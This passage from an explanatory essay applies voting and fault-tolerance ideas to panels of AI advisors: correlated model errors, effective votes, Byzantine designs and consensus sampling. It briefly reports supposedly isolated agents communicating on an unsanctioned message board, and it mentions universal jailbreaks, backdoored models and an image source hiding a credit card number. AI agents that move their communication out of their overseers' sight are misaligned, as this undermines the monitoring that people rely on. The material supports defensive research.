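- *Require large deposits, and take more from the minority when the vote is close.* If a voter can lose a $10,000 deposit, the promise has to exceed $10,100, and the attacker has to set aside about $5 million instead of $50,500. The attack still works for someone with that much money.
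- *Have honest voters share out the votes.* About 600 could vote "no" and 400 "yes", so that the truth wins and the attacker has to pay the 400. But anyone assigned to vote "no" could earn an extra dollar by switching, so the agreement tends to fall apart.

UMA relies partly on Lambur's argument that token holders would lose money if the oracle became known for false answers. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to what an attacker can gain from a particular market, and that it does not compensate the victims. *SoK* adds that a successful attack may lower the token's price, which makes the next attack cheaper.

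Permanently secret ballots would help prevent bribery, since an attacker can't reward a vote without knowing how the person voted. UMA's voters hide their votes until the end, which prevents early copying, but then reveal them, which lets a briber check who voted as agreed.

Liu and colleagues propose to let anyone who posts a bond appeal a vote to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could take the stake of anyone who voted for a false answer and use it to compensate the victims. The system would accept a disputed market only if the stake behind the vote was at least as large as the possible profit from a false result. In simulations based on past Polymarket and UMA data, voters' rewards were about $120 or less in 99% of the accepted markets, under medium assumptions about the cost of checking the facts.

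With a reviewer, voters would no longer be punished just for being in the minority, so they could safely contradict a mistaken majority. But users would have to trust the reviewer to be honest and accurate, and the vote was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also exclude ambiguous questions from their guarantee, because a reviewer can't fairly punish people for a wrong answer when no answer is clearly right.

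## Panels of AI advisors: how many independent votes they contain

If nine AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, their nine votes may carry little more information than two independent ones. The *effective number of votes* measures this loss by giving the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as the panel's.

### From correlation to votes

Let *r* be the average correlation between the errors of two advisors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each advisor is wrong on 10% of questions, two independent advisors are both wrong on 1% of them. If *r* is 0.4, they are both wrong on 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%.

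The share of correct votes on a panel varies from question to question. If a single vote has variance *v*, the share among *n* independent advisors has variance *v*/*n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because each vote tends to move with the *n* − 1 others. A panel of *m* independent advisors would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

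*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, which no panel with that correlation can exceed.

| Average correlation *r* | Nine advisors are worth | Limit for any number of advisors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 votes | None |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the formula and also proves a limit on accuracy. If a shared cause pushes the advisors' accuracy below one half on some questions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those questions.

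Suppose one question in ten is misleading, and each advisor is right 30% of the time on misleading questions and 95% of the time on the others. Suppose also that the advisors' errors are independent within each group of questions.

| Advisors | Majority right on ordinary questions | Majority right on misleading questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 21.6% | 91.5% |
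| 9 | Over 99.99% | 9.9% | 91.0% |
| 101 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% | 90.0% |

Here *r* is about 0.37, so nine advisors are equivalent to 2.3 independent votes. If the misleading questions had lowered accuracy only to 60%, a large enough panel would have answered those correctly too. A user therefore needs to know whether shared errors ever make most of the panel wrong, which the average correlation alone doesn't show.

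### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

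Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A panel made up of the best model from each vendor therefore tends to contain models that fail on the same questions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used such correlations to estimate how many independent votes a panel of nine models contained. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They answered 1,000 questions from each of four tests. Three tests came from a collection in which 100 people had answered every question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. In the fourth, the models chose the better of two replies to a user.

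| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other texts (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits? (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which reply is better? (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

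The predictions in the last column allow for each model's own pattern of errors. On the three tests with human answers, they also allow for some questions being harder than others. Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap on MNLI.

All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions, and that answer was wrong 29 times, or 9.1%. Kohli would have expected about 0.02% if the models' errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual results and those predicted for independent errors, except for one method that helped on one test and did harm on another.

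Two features of the study make the panel look somewhat worse than it was. Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best single model, which a user can't do without test questions. The average member was right about 67.5% of the time on MNLI, so the panel improved on a model chosen at random. People also disagreed about many of the questions, where a "wrong" answer may only be a minority view. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

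Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. The correlation is somewhat uncertain because there were few errors (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68).

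In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject 1,557 items: factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Each model judged each item four times, giving 174,384 votes. They measured the correlation between the hidden scores behind the models' votes, which is higher than the correlation between the votes themselves. For open models from different families, the average was about 0.6. That corresponds to an *r* of roughly 0.37 for advisors who are right 80% of the time, close to what Kohli found.

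Under Li and Hai's model, a majority vote among infinitely many such advisors would still be wrong 13.9% of the time, compared with 20% for a single advisor. They also found that the correlation between advisors' errors can differ between good and bad items. For example, if models share more errors on bad programs than on good ones, unanimous approval may be weaker evidence than it looks.

The most extreme figure comes from *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), which recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. In 177 cases, each model said "buy" or "sell" and the outcome about a month later was known. The models' errors in these cases had a correlation of 0.96, so the three together were worth 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single model, whereas three independent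 models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

This correlation is weak evidence about panels in general, because about 96% of the three-way calls were unanimous "buys", and models that all recommend buying are bound to be right or wrong together. Zhang also left out cases with a "hold" from any of the three models, which excludes milder disagreements. The data do show a shared tendency to recommend buying, and a unanimous "buy" from advisors who almost always recommend buying gives an investor little information about a particular stock.

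*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models' errors also correlate with those of another kind of AI judge, one built for making decisions, but the paper's data were not enough to identify the cause.

### Where panels helped

Voting improves some answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on mathematics and general knowledge. Averaged over four tests, a single answer with step-by-step reasoning was right 48.6% of the time, and a majority vote over several answers from the same model was right 53.2% of the time. This is probably because small models often make random errors, and on problems with many possible answers, those errors tend to produce different wrong answers, while correct solutions agree.

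Li and Hai found that when models gave yes-or-no verdicts, a majority of three answers from the same model was hardly better than one answer. The repeated answers were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00 in the hidden score.

Mixing strong and weak models can also help if they fail on different questions, as they did in Hossain and colleagues' tests. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. On a second test, about which of two replies was safer, the majority's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3%.

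But on RewardBench, the three leading models from different vendors did better without the added advisors, with a majority accuracy of 93.3%. Adding advisors can increase the number of effective votes without improving the verdict if the new ones are much less accurate. Hossain and colleagues also asked the five open models the questions in a second format, for ten votes in total. The effective number of votes rose from 2.8 to 3.8, but accuracy fell from 70.5% to 60.3%, partly because the ten votes often tied and the researchers counted ties as errors.

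A user with only a few questions with known answers can at least check which advisor or combination does best on them. In Kohli's data, people were more independent of one another than the models were. Ten people drawn from the annotator pool were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so adding a person may contribute more than adding a tenth model.

### Why good panels still split

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that a panel hasn't necessarily failed when five advisors say "safe" and four say "unsafe", though a user may conclude that it has. The paper defines *visible dissent* as at least two votes on each side and calculates how often it occurs among independent, equally accurate advisors.

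Adding independent advisors to a panel makes its majority more reliable but also makes dissent more common. Nine advisors who are each right 90% of the time all agree on only 39% of questions. At least two dissent from the majority on 22.5% of questions, although the majority is right 99.9% of the time. With 20 such advisors, at least two dissent on about 61% of questions, while the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

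Sasahara and colleagues find that if advisors are at least 80% accurate, a correct majority is more likely than a visible split, whatever the size of the panel. Below 80%, splits become more likely than correct majorities once the panel is large enough. For advisors who are right 70% of the time, this happens with 14 or more advisors.

The size of a split still helps show how reliable the majority is on a particular question. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵈ, where *p* is each advisor's accuracy and *d* is the majority's lead in votes. A majority of 14 advisors who are each right 70% of the time is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote. After a 5–4 vote, the lead is one, so the majority is exactly as reliable as a single advisor. It is therefore reasonable for a user to trust a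 narrow majority less.

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents from different vendors debate 1,754 questions. The agents split two to one on 686 of them, and the minority was right in 175 of those cases (25.5%). He, Qiao and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors. But by the same formula, three independent advisors who are each right about three quarters of the time would produce nearly the same figure on yes-or-no questions, because a two-to-one majority is right only as often as a single advisor.

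Too little dissent among advisors can be more worrying than too much. If advisors are right 90% of the time on test questions of similar difficulty but agree unanimously far more often than 39% of the time, they probably share errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortage of dissent a "dissent deficit" and caution that easy questions or differences in the advisors' accuracy can also cause it.

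### Which advisors are separate?

Repeated answers from one model are the clearest case of votes that only look independent, much like several validators run by one owner. Models sold under different names may not be independent either. Kim and colleagues found that two models from Meta's Llama family, one of them built on a related text-only model, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.87% of theirs, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

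Matching mistakes revealed this overlap, just as matching block templates revealed that some mining pools were relaying AntPool's work. A user can test for it by asking the advisors questions with known answers and comparing their wrong answers. A close match shows that the advisors share something but, as with the pools, doesn't prove common ownership.

For honest errors, it matters little whether two models come from the same developer. In Kohli's data, models from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9.

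The vendor matters much more for corruption. A company can change all its models at once. An intruder who breaks into the company can do the same, as the attackers of Ronin and LayerZero Labs did with keys and data. Shared instructions or documents can affect models from every vendor. If all nine advisors read the same false report, they may all repeat it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) also mentions universal jailbreaks, prompts that make many different models ignore their safety training.

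Even separate models may not vote independently if they can exchange messages. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

An adversary structure, the list of groups that could fail together, makes these dangers easier to compare. Suppose a user consults nine advisors, three each from vendors A, B and C, and the only danger is that one vendor's models all become corrupted. The list then has three sets of three advisors. If any one set fails, the other six advisors can outvote it, provided they are right. A majority vote among nine tolerates any four corrupted advisors, but here each vendor's three advisors fail together, so the panel can survive the corruption of one vendor but not two.

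If A and B build their products on the same base model, the list of groups that could fail together shrinks to two, the six advisors from A and B and the three from C. Together they cover the whole panel. If A and B's advisors say "safe" and C's say "unsafe", the user can't tell whether the base model or vendor C is at fault. Any rule that picks an answer will be wrong in one of the two cases.

If the user required seven votes, neither group could impose a false verdict, but either could prevent any verdict. Adding more advisors from A or B would change nothing. A fourth vendor, D, with its own base model would help, because the user could then give one vote each to the shared base model, C and D, and accept any answer that two of the three support. A prompt that misleads every advisor adds a set containing the whole panel to the list, and no way of counting votes can protect against that.

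### Byzantine fault tolerance for AI

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose to build AI systems from several models that must agree before the system acts. They adopt the rule from the generals' problem: tolerating *f* faulty models takes 3*f* + 1 models in total. To tolerate one, four models would process the same input, exchange proposals and confirmations, and act only on a result that at least three support.

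The approach does not require any particular model to be trustworthy. A single model with a planted fault or a hidden aim could not act alone. The approach takes at least four times the computation and adds a delay for each round of messages.

The requirement of 3*f* + 1 guards against traitors who tell different participants different things. Traitors can't do this if the user collects one verdict directly from each advisor and counts the votes, so 2*f* + 1 advisors are enough, as long as the honest ones are always right. The larger number is useful when the models must coordinate with each other, as in a swarm of drones.

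Neither number is enough if honest models make the same mistakes, since wrong answers count as faults too. Under the 3*f* + 1 rule, nine models tolerate two faults. The majority of Kohli's panel was wrong on 28% of the MNLI questions, so at least five of the nine models were wrong on each of those. On RewardBench, where the questions had clearer answers, at least five were wrong on 7.3% of them. The panel therefore regularly had more than two faults without any attack.

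deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that the guarantee is void if one flaw affects more than *f* models, and that models with a shared bias could agree on a bad decision. Their remedy is diversity in design, training data and vendors. They point to the Space Shuttle, which had four computers with identical software and a fifth with independently written software as a backup. But Knight and Leveson's separately written programs still failed together, and so did models from different vendors in the studies above. deVadoss and Artzt list the creation of models with uncorrelated errors as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, the independence that their design needs is a hope rather than a property of the models available.

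Voting can also override the one advisor that detected something the others missed. In one example, a self-driving car has five modules. Four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. That is the right decision if the fifth module is faulty, but if it has the only sensor that can detect the person, the vote causes an accident. Since braking for a bag does much less harm than hitting a person, a sensible rule might let one or two votes stop the car.

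### Rules for when agreement is lacking

A simple majority of nine always produces a verdict on a yes-or-no question, however weak the support. A user can instead require more votes and treat anything less as no answer. In the earlier example of nine advisors, two were corrupted and the other seven were each right 90% of the time, independently of one another. Raising the number of votes required has this effect:

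| Votes required | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 47.8% | 0.02% | 52.2% |
| 8 | 0% | Under 0.01% | Almost always |

This is the trade between safety and liveness again. At eight votes, the two corrupted advisors can block every correct verdict.

Shared errors weaken the protection considerably. If Kohli's panel had answered the MNLI questions only when all nine models agreed, it would have left 68% of them unanswered and still been wrong on 9.1% of the rest. That is lower than the simple majority's 28% error rate, but far higher than a user would expect from the table.

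Whether to accept such a verdict depends on how much harm an error would do. Aksu gives a standard rule that a user should act only if the chance of being wrong is smaller than the harm of having no answer divided by the harm of a wrong one. If a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as none, the user should act only on verdicts that are more than 90% likely to be right. Only Kohli's unanimous verdicts, which were right 90.9% of the time, would pass, since the rest were right 63.1% of the time.

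Li and Hai tested this kind of adjustment by choosing a voting threshold for each panel on half of their items and measuring the results on the other half. Choosing the threshold based on the losses from wrong approvals and wrong rejections, while assuming independent errors, reduced the average loss by 12.9% compared with a simple majority. Accounting for correlation as well increased the reduction to 15.7%. So most of the benefit came from weighing the two kinds of error, which a user can do without measuring correlations.

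### Consensus sampling

Counting votes doesn't work for long answers, because two models almost never write the same program or essay word for word. Kalai and colleagues propose *consensus sampling* for such cases. It uses the fact that a language model can calculate the probability with which it would have written any given text. The user has *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which ones. The method works as follows:

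1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability with which each of the *k* models would have written exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these figures divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After *R* rejections, give no answer.

If only one model could have written the text, the lowest probabilities are zero and the method rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. This bound holds for any definition of "unsafe", even one nobody has written down.

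Suppose two of three models give a harmful answer to a yes-or-no question 1% of the time, and the third always does. With *s* = 2, each round has a 1% chance of ending in the harmful answer, a 49.5% chance of ending in the good one and a 49.5% chance of going on. Over at most five rounds, the method gives the harmful answer 1.9% of the time, well below the guaranteed maximum of 5%, and no answer 3% of the time. A majority vote is wrong 2.0% of the time, so the method offers little over voting on short questions, and its advantage is in texts and images that can hide something.

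The guarantee against unsafe answers tolerates *k* − *s* bad models. To get an answer, the user needs enough models that could plausibly have written the same text, and *s* bad models can prevent this by putting all their probability on other texts. The method can therefore still answer when up to *s* − 1 bad models try to block it, provided the remaining models overlap. The two numbers add up to *k* − 1, the same total as for the thefts and losses a shared key can survive. With nine models and *s* = 5, the method tolerates four bad models in both respects. This is why Kalai and colleagues need a safe majority to guarantee answers as well as safety.

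In a small experiment, one of three image sources hid a fictitious credit card number in pictures that looked normal. Choosing a source at random would have produced such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling produced none over 30 prompts. It returned no picture in 37% of cases with one round of sampling, but always returned one with four rounds. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check. The bad source was easy to catch because it assigned its own pictures a probability of one and all others zero. The sample was also small, and 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

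The greatest practical obstacle is that two safe language models may give almost no probability to each other's long answers, in which case the method would nearly always refuse. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that tosses a coin after the last round and, half of the time, returns one of the rejected answers instead of refusing. The user gets more answers, but if the safe models' likely answers don't overlap, the returned answer may be one that only a bad model would have written.

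Consensus sampling also does not protect against a mistake that the supposedly safe models share. If most of them have learned the same false statement about a drug, they will give it a high probability, and the method will accept it.

### Where advisors differ from ledgers

Unlike Ethereum's validators, AI advisors post no deposit. Even if their vendors posted one, it would be hard to decide when to take it, because a wrong answer may be an honest mistake and a changed answer may be a correction. Penalizing advisors that disagree with the majority would reward them for predicting one another's answers, as in UMA's votes.

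Miners can also undo some mistakes on a ledger, as Bitcoin's did in 2013 and Litecoin's in 2026. A patient who takes two drugs on a panel's advice can't undo having taken them by asking a better panel the next day. Asking the same advisors again also adds almost no evidence, unlike waiting on a blockchain payment, which makes it safer.

The most important difference is that users of a ledger can check blocks themselves. People usually ask an AI panel about a medical scan because they can't judge the scan themselves. This puts them in the same position as the lightweight wallets that followed invalid Bitcoin blocks in 2015.

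When answers can be checked, checking them is often more useful than collecting many votes. Aksu considers advisors who are right 55% of the time and a user who wants to be 99.9% sure. He estimates that this takes about 1,400 independent votes. The user can instead apply five independent checks, each of which passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and keep asking until an answer passes all five. Each passed check multiplies the odds that the answer is right by four. The whole process takes a few dozen steps.

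Users can run a program against tests or verify a formal proof with a proof checker, so they have little reason to rely on a vote for such questions. But the checks must also be independent. Five AI systems that assess an answer are five more advisors, and if they share the blind spot of the system that wrote it, they will miss the same mistake.
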